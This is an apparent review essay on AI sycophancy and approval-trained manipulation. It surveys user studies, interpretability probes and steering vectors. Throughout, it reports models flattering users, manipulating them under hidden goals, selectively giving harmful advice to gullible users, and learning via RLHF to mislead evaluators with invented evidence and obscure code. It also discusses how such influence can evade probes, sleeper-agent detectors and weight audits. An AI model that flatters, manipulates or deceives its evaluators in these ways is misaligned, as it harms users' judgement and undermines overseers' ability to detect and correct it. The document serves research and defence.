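
A single conversation cannot show whether small effects build up. In their longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics the team had designed around questionable behaviour, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

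Only one of the study's four main outcomes differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. The groups did not differ significantly in how understood people felt by other humans, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or whether they thought themselves better than average.

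The group with the sycophantic chatbot was also less satisfied with its social life, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This difference is small. A randomly chosen person from that group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their friends by a higher standard after talking with a chatbot that understands them effortlessly. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations among survey answers.

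People in the sycophantic group felt better after their conversations than those in the neutral group, but this advantage, like most of the chatbot's immediate effects, didn't grow over time. Only their feeling that the chatbot understood them increased, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues also found that their effects held across personality and demographic groups. These results suggest that such traits would not be enough to identify gameable users like those simulated by Williams and colleagues, though a small group of such users could still exist.

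### Four weeks with a warmer or colder companion

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled a chatbot's behaviour more finely. They studied relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot acts like a companion, for example by simulating emotion, claiming to have had experiences or showing a personal interest in the user. They trained a steering vector v for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and added a multiple of it to the model's activations h at one layer:

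h → h + λ·v.

The trial used five steering strengths, from λ = −1 (coldest) through 0 (the chatbot's usual behavior) to 1 (warmest), in steps of 0.5. The team chose steering over written instructions partly because users can persuade a chatbot to ignore instructions. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" hardly changed a steered model's behavior.

The vector also raised scores on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ, but it still varied warmth and sycophancy together, so it cannot separate their effects.

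The team recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the others debated government policy. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
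| Felt that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believed that AI systems are conscious | +4.9 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more in the twentieth, partly because people came to like the cold versions more. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased, and it increased faster with the warm versions. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy.

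Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they compare to the separation of "wanting" from "liking" in addiction. They estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce one more such person. The comparison with addiction seems too strong. They measured wanting by how sad people were that the week's conversations had ended, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Someone who was mildly sorry that the study was ending could fit the profile.

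The study also included a behavioral measure. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall on this measure.

The increased desire for AI companionship is the finding most relevant to the training loop. People found the warm chatbots less engaging over time, so later ratings would partly correct the error of a company that had relied on first impressions. Counting return visits might not correct it, because people who want more AI companionship could keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less. However, the trial measured intentions and paid participants to return, so it doesn't show whether they would have come back on their own.

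### How much agreement people reward

These experiments set the chatbot's behaviour directly, so they do not show that training on approval produces that behaviour. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using ratings from an earlier study in which 1,500 people had rated replies in their own conversations with chatbots. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues used these ratings to fine-tune two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everybody's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned a set of numbers representing each person's tastes.

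Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned models, the original model, and one given a written description of the person. When they rated the whole conversation, they scored the personalized fine-tuned model about 6 points higher out of 100 than the original, and the pooled one about 4 points higher. Tailoring the model to individuals therefore added little to the gain from learning people's preferences in general.

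Fine-tuning also increased sycophancy by 0.50 and relationship-seeking by 0.63 on scales from 1 to 10, and made replies longer and more specific. These figures combine the two fine-tuned models, so they show the side effects of training on people's preferences, not of personalization in particular. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues also tested another form of personalization, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations, and found few effects. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend but did not make it more engaging.

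In PRISM-X, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, holding length and the other traits constant. If this relationship is causal, the half-point increase in sycophancy accounts for about 1 of the 4 to 6 points that fine-tuning added to ratings. Greater specificity accounts for about 2. People seem to have rewarded both useful detail and sycophancy, so a developer who stopped training on their approval would avoid the sycophancy but lose some of the useful detail.

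The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as the real ones did, which supports using simulated feedback to study sycophancy. But when the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite model as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

However, people do not always prefer more sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which was already sycophantic. In the four-week trial, people liked moderately warm versions best.

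So approval seems to rise with agreeableness up to a point and then fall. Training on approval would push a model towards the level of agreeableness that people enjoy most, rather than towards ever more flattery. That level may differ between people, and the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to tell users apart.

### Models instructed to steer people

In other experiments, researchers assigned the model a goal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro and were not told that it was arguing for one option.

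In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read information cards that were also one-sided, so the studies tested whether talking with the model influenced people more than biased reading did. Participants stated their position before and after, then faced choices with real consequences, including one about money.

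The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied between subjects and countries. The number of manipulative tactics it used did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A developer who counts these tactics in transcripts, or filters them out of training data, may therefore get a poor estimate of the effect on users.

These studies show that a current model can influence people when instructed to. They provide little evidence about whether training on user approval would lead a model to try this on its own, because the researchers gave the model that goal in every conversation. Some of the measured influence may also have come from honest argument, which the researchers' measure of success did not distinguish from manipulation.

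*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment on resisting such influence, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives as they talked, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards its objective. In Cheng's experiments, knowing that an AI had written the reply made no difference. Together, these results suggest that people need to know how an adviser is trying to influence them, not just that it is an AI.

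Part of the 78% may reflect participants' reluctance to say that a chatbot had swayed them just after a label called it manipulative. An interface that labels manipulation would also be harder to build for a chatbot trained for approval, because its supportive replies may look the same whether or not the person deserves support.

### How long the changes lasted

In most of these experiments, researchers took their final measurements in the same session as the conversation.

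| Study | Exposure | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply, or one eight-turn chat | Same session |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chats of up to four minutes | The decision that followed |
| Batista and Griffiths | Three rounds of a guessing game | Same session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, conflict study | One conversation | After the conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longer study | 12 conversations | End of the third week |
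| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial | A conversation every weekday | Final session |
| Kirk and colleagues, single-exposure trial | One session | About a month later |
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X | One sitting of about an hour | Same session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One conversation | Straight afterwards |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | One conversation | Straight afterwards |

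The two longer studies followed people for weeks, but took their last measurements while people were still using the chatbots or had only just stopped. They show that effects can continue during use, but not whether they last afterward. Only the single-exposure trial, with 1,506 people, tested for effects after a long break. A month after one session, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were not significantly more interested in AI companionship, or more inclined to think AI is conscious, than those who had talked to a cold one. The trial measured these two outcomes only at the follow-up, so an effect may have appeared and faded, or never occurred.

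PRISM-X covers a longer period but has no comparison group. In 2023 its participants wrote descriptions of how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025 the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence against a rapid change in what people want from AI. However, PRISM-X showed participants their own words and asked whether they still agreed, which encourages them to say yes. What people want from a chatbot is also only a small part of what they value.

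One can therefore object that these experiments measure brief shifts in survey answers, not changes in values. The objection is right about values, because Cheng's scales measure a judgment about one quarrel, and the four-week trial measured feelings, beliefs about AI and a desire for companionship. The woman could become surer that she was right about the money without changing her beliefs about what relatives owe each other.

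A brief shift can still have lasting consequences, for example if the woman feels sure of herself for a single evening and sends a message that ends the relationship. Training can also reinforce replies with temporary effects, because she presses the thumbs-up before the effects fade. But fading effects would reduce the reward from the long-run strategy in Carroll and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the person staying changed.

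To test for value shift, researchers could wait several months after participants stopped using the chatbot, then ask them to judge a stranger's quarrel that resembled their own. Participants whose values had shifted should judge the stranger differently than a comparison group does, while those who had only become more confident about their own case should not.

Such results are missing partly because of limits on what researchers are allowed to do. Akbulut and colleagues limited their studies to low-level harm on ethical grounds, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also stresses the need to avoid long-term harm to participants. A team that expected sycophancy to change people's values permanently would struggle to justify causing that change. A company whose chatbot is already sycophantic could instead make it less so for a random half of its users and follow both groups.

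## What has been measured inside models

A model's written reasoning may not show what training has taught it, but researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Several teams have found activations associated with sycophancy, but the findings vary by model, kind of sycophancy and method.

### How researchers read and change activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Researchers can record the numbers at any of these steps.

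To train a probe, they collect text that shows a behaviour and text that doesn't, run both through the model, and record an activation h for each example. They then fit a classifier, usually a logistic regression:

P(sycophantic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The term w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels, while the language model stays the same. Researchers then test the probe on new examples. Many report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

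A steering vector can be even simpler. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compute

v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it).

If activations had only two numbers, and sycophantic replies averaged (3, 1) and other replies (1, 2), v would be the difference, (2, −1). Researchers add a multiple of v to the activations during a new conversation. A positive multiple should make the replies more sycophantic and a negative one less. Kirk and colleagues did this with a vector made in a different way to set a chatbot's warmth.

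### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict a behaviour. This is a fairly weak finding, because activations contain a lot of information about the text, and much of it may have no effect on the behaviour. If people who received sycophantic replies wrote longer messages, a probe could predict sycophancy from message length. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the replies change.

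Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Google's Gemma 2 about 950 situations involving social pressure, each with a system prompt that set one of three motives for agreeing: warmth, a desire for approval, or fear of conflict. Probes identified the motive with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, compared with 57.8% for a classifier that saw only the text of the replies.

The team then found the eight directions that best captured each motive's effect on the activations. Adding them to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval, 86% for warmth and 40% for fear of conflict. Removing them from a run with the motive prompt changed the output less than 7% as much as erasing the whole layer would have. So a direction can be easy to read from the activations, and adding it can produce the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

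The removal test is limited because Jain and colleagues removed the directions at only one layer and only for the last token, so the model may have recovered the same information from other tokens. The perfect probe accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a probe could succeed by detecting which system prompt the model had received. When the team used the situations without those prompts, accuracy at layer 18 was still 96.7%, but the probe could have been detecting differences in wording between situations that invite flattery and those that threaten a quarrel.

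### Agreement, praise and opinions

Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions to separate three behaviours, whereas researchers often treat sycophancy as one trait with one direction. Genuine agreement means repeating a user's correct claim. Sycophantic agreement means repeating an incorrect one, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, even though the model answers a neutral question correctly. The third is praise, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

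They compared the directions for these behaviours using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of their main model, Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

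They then steered each behaviour separately. The table shows average changes across all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
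| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The first direction could represent falsehood rather than sycophancy, because in this dataset sycophantic agreement always produces a false statement and genuine agreement a true one. The steering results are partial evidence against this. A vector that made the model say false things would have made it contradict users who were right, reducing genuine agreement, but genuine agreement hardly changed. Vennemeyer and colleagues still regard the relation between sycophancy and dishonesty as an open question.

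The separation was weaker in more realistic conversations. On a test in which users press a false belief over several turns, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times it changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

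All these tests use questions with a correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore compared factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. The assistant shows opinion sycophancy if it then endorses the user's opinion as its own.

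They trained probes on one kind and tested them on both. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent factual and opinion sycophancy similarly, since its steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama the similarity was −0.11. Llama's opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while its factual vector changed it by 19. A developer who monitored Llama with a probe trained on factual errors could therefore miss most cases where it takes a user's side in a family quarrel.

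Baez and colleagues also found that steering Llama with two separate vectors reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined vector. The lowest rates they reached without spoiling too many replies were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector. Some improvement is expected because two adjustable strengths allow more tuning than one.

### Attention heads and two small models

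Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user doubts it. Their probes on Gemma-3-4B reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs, but steering along those directions did little to reduce the tendency. Steering worked better in a small set of middle-layer attention heads, which the team chose because probes were most accurate on those heads.

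| Share of correct answers reversed | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering along random directions, as a control, lowered Llama's rate by 9 percentage points, so the similar reductions from steering its MLPs or residual stream are not evidence that those probes found anything the model uses.

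Gemma's improvement is also less certain than Llama's. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If the set was that size, Gemma went from reversing 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's drop from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 is unlikely to be chance. On a second set of questions, attention-head steering reduced Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as the written instruction did.

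The influential heads attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection and the model's apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering reduces the weight of these passages, so the model relies more on its first answer. They treat the attention patterns as a correlation, not a full explanation. They also steered Gemma along a previously published direction for truthfulness. Its answers became more accurate, but it changed them after pushback as often as before.

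In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a linear direction in model activations that represents giving in to pushback, and found none useful for steering. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and pushed back on the answers in four ways. The models replaced correct answers with wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer, then took the difference between average activations when the model gave in and when it held firm on the same question.

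In a pilot, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the 52 examples from Qwen used to compute it, but when Aamir and Bin Adil tested it on questions they had left out, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, about thirty times the number of examples. With that many numbers, a direction can separate the examples used to compute it under almost any labelling.

With the full data, the best results on left-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a useful direction. Llama's result was no better than shuffled labels could produce. The same procedure detected, with an AUROC of 1, whether a prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a direction when one existed. The researchers had planned to try changing the models' behaviour only if the direction passed their test, so they ran no causal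 experiment.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Largest model | Text included when activations were read | Best reading | Causal test in that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Question and reply | AUROC above 0.97 | Large, selective effect |
| Baez and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Whole conversation | AUROC 0.98 | Large effect, shared by both kinds |
| Genadi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Example conversations with the second answer | 99.6% accuracy | Small effect, only in attention heads |
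| Aamir and Bin Adil | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Everything before the second answer | AUROC 0.58 | None |

Much of the difference in probe accuracy probably comes from when the activations were recorded. A sycophantic second answer may begin "You are absolutely correct", and an activation recorded after those words will reflect them. Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether activations predict that the model is about to give in, which is a much harder task. Their result is consistent with the finding that sycophancy is easy to recognize once the model has produced it.

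A probe that flags a reply after it is written may still help a developer, for instance to filter training conversations, but a language model that reads the reply can do the same job. A probe is more useful if it detects something the text doesn't reveal, for example that a chatbot discouraged a user from making a booking because its booking tool had failed.

The steering results conflict too. Genadi and colleagues had little success in the residual stream, while Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues got large effects there. Genadi's team steered along the weights of a trained probe, and the other two teams steered along a difference between average activations. These directions can be very different. Suppose sycophantic replies raise one number in the activation by 10, but this number also varies by about 10 for unrelated reasons. They raise a second number by only 0.1, but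 this one varies by only 0.01. A good classifier relies almost entirely on the second number because it is more reliable, whereas the difference between averages points almost entirely along the first. If the first number drives the behaviour, steering along the probe's weights will do very little.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by comparing the two kinds of direction on the same models and questions. Model size is another possible cause. Aamir and Bin Adil state that their result applies only to small models, one position in the text and one kind of direction, and that results might differ for larger models or attention heads.

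Models of similar size can also differ in how they behave under pressure. Of the two small models, Qwen abandoned correct answers more often when asked "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than after an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama did so more often after the emotional appeal (52.4% against 37.8%). Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the two companies' training data may have rewarded different kinds of deference. If so, developers would have to repeat the internal measurements for each model, and perhaps for each new version.

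### Measuring degrees of a trait

A probe that sorts replies into two groups can't show much about whether training has made a model slightly more sycophantic. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that change with the degree of sycophancy. They had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels per prompt.

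Researchers passed the activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features. The autoencoder had 65,536 features, with about 91 active at a time. The researchers kept only the features whose average strength never fell as sycophancy, or its opposite, increased. Weakening or opposing the sycophantic features reduced sycophancy more than the other methods they compared, including persona vectors.

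Some of the selected features have surprising descriptions, such as formal greetings in several languages or grand claims of authority in role-play. These features may partly reflect the style of an exaggerated rewrite. The team found that politeness, hedging and sentiment changed only modestly between levels. It also noticed that the model's supposedly neutral replies already leaned towards sycophancy.

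Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are differences between average activations for character traits, with sycophancy as one of the traits. An automated process constructs them. A developer could use such a vector to measure how far training has moved a model. If the model's average activation on a fixed set of texts is h₀ before training and h₁ afterwards, the shift is

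(h₁ − h₀)·v / (v·v).

A result of 1 means the model has moved the whole distance from ordinary to sycophantic replies. With the vector (2, −1) from the earlier example, a move from (1, 2) to (2, 2) gives 2/5, or 40% of that distance. Both models have to be measured on the same texts, because otherwise the shift could come from differences in the words they write.

A measure of how far a model has moved along a sycophancy vector would be easy to misread. A general sycophancy vector can mix agreement with praise, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, so a model that had only become more complimentary might seem more deferential. Aamir and Bin Adil describe work by Kelkar and colleagues in which persona vectors for doubt and scrutiny achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, although they pointed in a largely different direction. A model could therefore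 become less sycophantic without moving far along the sycophancy vector.

### What a model represents about its user

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red and sound advice to others. The same weights produced both, so the activations must have differed between the two groups. A representation of the colour red, linked by training to harmful advice, would have been enough to change the replies, so the model need not have represented anyone as gullible.

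Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, tried to capture a user's preferences directly. When a user asks an assistant to revise its reply, for example by making it shorter or showing the derivation, they subtract the model's activation for the first reply from its activation for a revised one. They average these differences over many conversations to get a vector for that user, then add it to the model's activations when she asks something new. They don't change the model's weights or show the model her history.

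They tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Another language model played each user and compared replies on topics that had not been used to make the vector. The best version raised the models' ratings by 241 and 250 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered model. The team reports that the gain depended on using the matching user's vector and on adding it instead of subtracting it.

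This shows that a single direction can carry something specific about what a user wants, but the researchers calculated that direction from outside the model, so the result isn't evidence that a model forms one by itself. They also simulated the users and the judge, and picking the best of several versions makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

The method would also work on other kinds of preferences. If the woman kept asking for replies that took her side, her vector would probably point towards agreement. The assistant would then adapt to her approval without any change to its weights, so an auditor who inspected only the weights would not detect this.

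### A probe that failed on a model trained to persuade evaluators

An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), came closer to examining the effects of training models for approval. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning, then tested whether people could still spot the models' mistakes. In a reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote Python programs.

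In one version of the reading task, the reward model imitated evaluators' judgments of such arguments. In the other, it had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter their own prompts and pick the better of two replies, so their choices are a form of user approval. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward stood in for a hurried human check and matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

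The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| | Reading, evaluator reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
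| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, a faulty program passed every test the evaluator thought of. When the team trained models on correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

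Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem from activations. They started with a probe that other researchers had developed for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. The probe's direction was the difference in activations between answering no and answering yes to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". It had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues replaced the projection onto this direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better on their own model than guessing.

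Wen and colleagues concluded that methods that detect planted deception may fail on deception that arises from ordinary training. The warning is sensible, but the failure they observed may have a simpler explanation. A sleeper agent's prompt contains a trigger, which gives its activations an obvious feature that separates sabotaged programs from normal ones. Wen's model had no trigger, and it may have made mistakes without representing them as mistakes. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions the model could answer correctly, whereas Wen and colleagues report no such filter.

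The probe result is also weaker evidence about approval than the study's title suggests. The paper illustrates the result with correct and incorrect programs, so the result probably comes from the programming model, whose reward came from automatic tests.

### What researchers have tried since

The human results are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found what they consider major bugs. (Carroll also worked on the DR-MDP paper and on the experiments with simulated user feedback.) In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, and the language model received only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model can improve only by sounding convincing if it can't find the right answer and its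 reward doesn't depend on that answer.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to over 70% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference, though the newer model or prompt also mattered. They did not repeat the evaluations with people, the probe test or the programming task, where they found milder problems.

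Wen and colleagues replied that they made the rewards flawed on purpose, since people with little time can't check a long article either. But the paper doesn't mention that the passages were shortened, so readers could not have known how little text the model had. The reading results are best taken as evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its evaluator can check an answer. That situation is unrealistic for a reading test but common in personal advice, which usually rests on one person's account.

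Chandna and colleagues say that models in products trained on user feedback have already been rewarded for misleading people. They question only how much Wen's experiments show about training on annotators' ratings.

Later studies trained their probes on examples of sycophancy itself rather than planted deception, which helps explain why those probes did so much better. But they used finished chat models, which had already gone through many kinds of training. None of the studies described here recorded a model's activations before and after training on user approval. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest comparing chat models with the base models they came from, which would show the combined effect of all the later training. Isolating the effect of approval would require models that differ only in how much weight approval had in training, like the three versions Meta trained on predicted hearts.

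## Whether learned influence must leave an internal trace

Researchers can only reason about whether learned influence leaves an internal trace until they record a model's activations before and after training on user approval. There are good arguments both that the influence must leave a trace and that it doesn't have to. These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different questions.

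### One model and two groups of users

Suppose an assistant hears from people who have quarrelled with a relative. On Monday it gives each user either a one-sided reply, which takes the user's side, or a balanced one. On Tuesday it answers a follow-up question, and its answer doesn't depend on what it said on Monday. Half of the users live alone and half live with family, but the assistant can't tell which from their messages. All the numbers here are invented.

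Users like Monday's one-sided and balanced replies equally. But people who live alone and get the one-sided reply believe by Tuesday that nobody owes anything to a relative who makes them unhappy. 80% of them give the follow-up answer a thumbs-up, compared with 60% of those who live alone and get the balanced reply. People who live with family hear the other side over dinner and keep their old view, and 60% of them give the follow-up answer a thumbs-up whichever reply they got on Monday.

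A one-sided reply on Monday earns an average of 0.1 extra thumbs-ups per user. If the company's training credits Monday's reply with Tuesday's ratings, it will favour one-sided replies. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, with β at 10 and a starting rate of 30%, the best policy gives one-sided replies 54% of the time. This rate is the same for every user because the model can't distinguish those who live alone from those who don't.

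The finished model has one set of weights and answers people who live alone the same way it answers others, but it changes only the views of those who live alone. If they moved in with their families, the influence would disappear without any change to the model. An auditor who examined the model's activations could find a tendency to take sides, but could not tell from them whose views it changes.

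The model also does not need to represent anyone's change of mind. People's views changed, their ratings rose, and training on those ratings made one-sided replies more probable. If nobody's views changed, but all users enjoyed one-sided replies a little more and gave them a thumbs-up ten percentage points more often, the reward gap would again be 0.1 and the best policy would be the same. The models trained in these two cases could have identical weights, even though only the first learned its habit because its replies changed users' views.

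This is a strong reason to think that influence can exist only in the training loop, but it assumes that the auditor sees only the released model. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also train a second network to predict later reward. If influence produced the habit, that network's predictions would have to reflect the dependence of Tuesday's ratings on Monday's reply. Developers don't normally release this network, so the clearest record of the influence might remain in the training system.

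Carroll and colleagues describe repeated retraining and tuning as a route to long-term manipulation. If the pressure to influence users comes from this process, there may be no network that encodes the fact that influence is rewarded. That information is then spread across a series of business decisions, and possibly nobody at the company knows it either.

### What a model must compute to treat users differently

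The model in that example treats everyone alike, but the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice mainly to gameable users, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

The chatbots' activations must therefore have differed between the two groups at every layer. If the activations throughout any layer had been identical, any given reply would have been just as likely in one conversation as in the other.

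A difference in activations proves little, because activations differ whenever two texts differ, and they already differed before the chatbots received any feedback. In the favourite-colour version of the experiment, feedback training added the connection between liking red and getting harmful advice, so that connection is the trace worth looking for.

If a model's replies to the same text have changed, its weights must have changed. But training on approval alters advice and also tone, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed for tone. A list of changed weights doesn't show which changes matter for influence.

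The trace may also lie partly outside the weights. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could train a chatbot through its memory, even unintentionally, to behave harmfully only with them. An auditor would then have to examine that memory as well as the model.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals, each made up of several steps, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. A chatbot's environment includes the user, so the result seems to imply that an assistant that could lead people to any of a wide range of opinions, on request and over many turns, would have to contain information about how people change.

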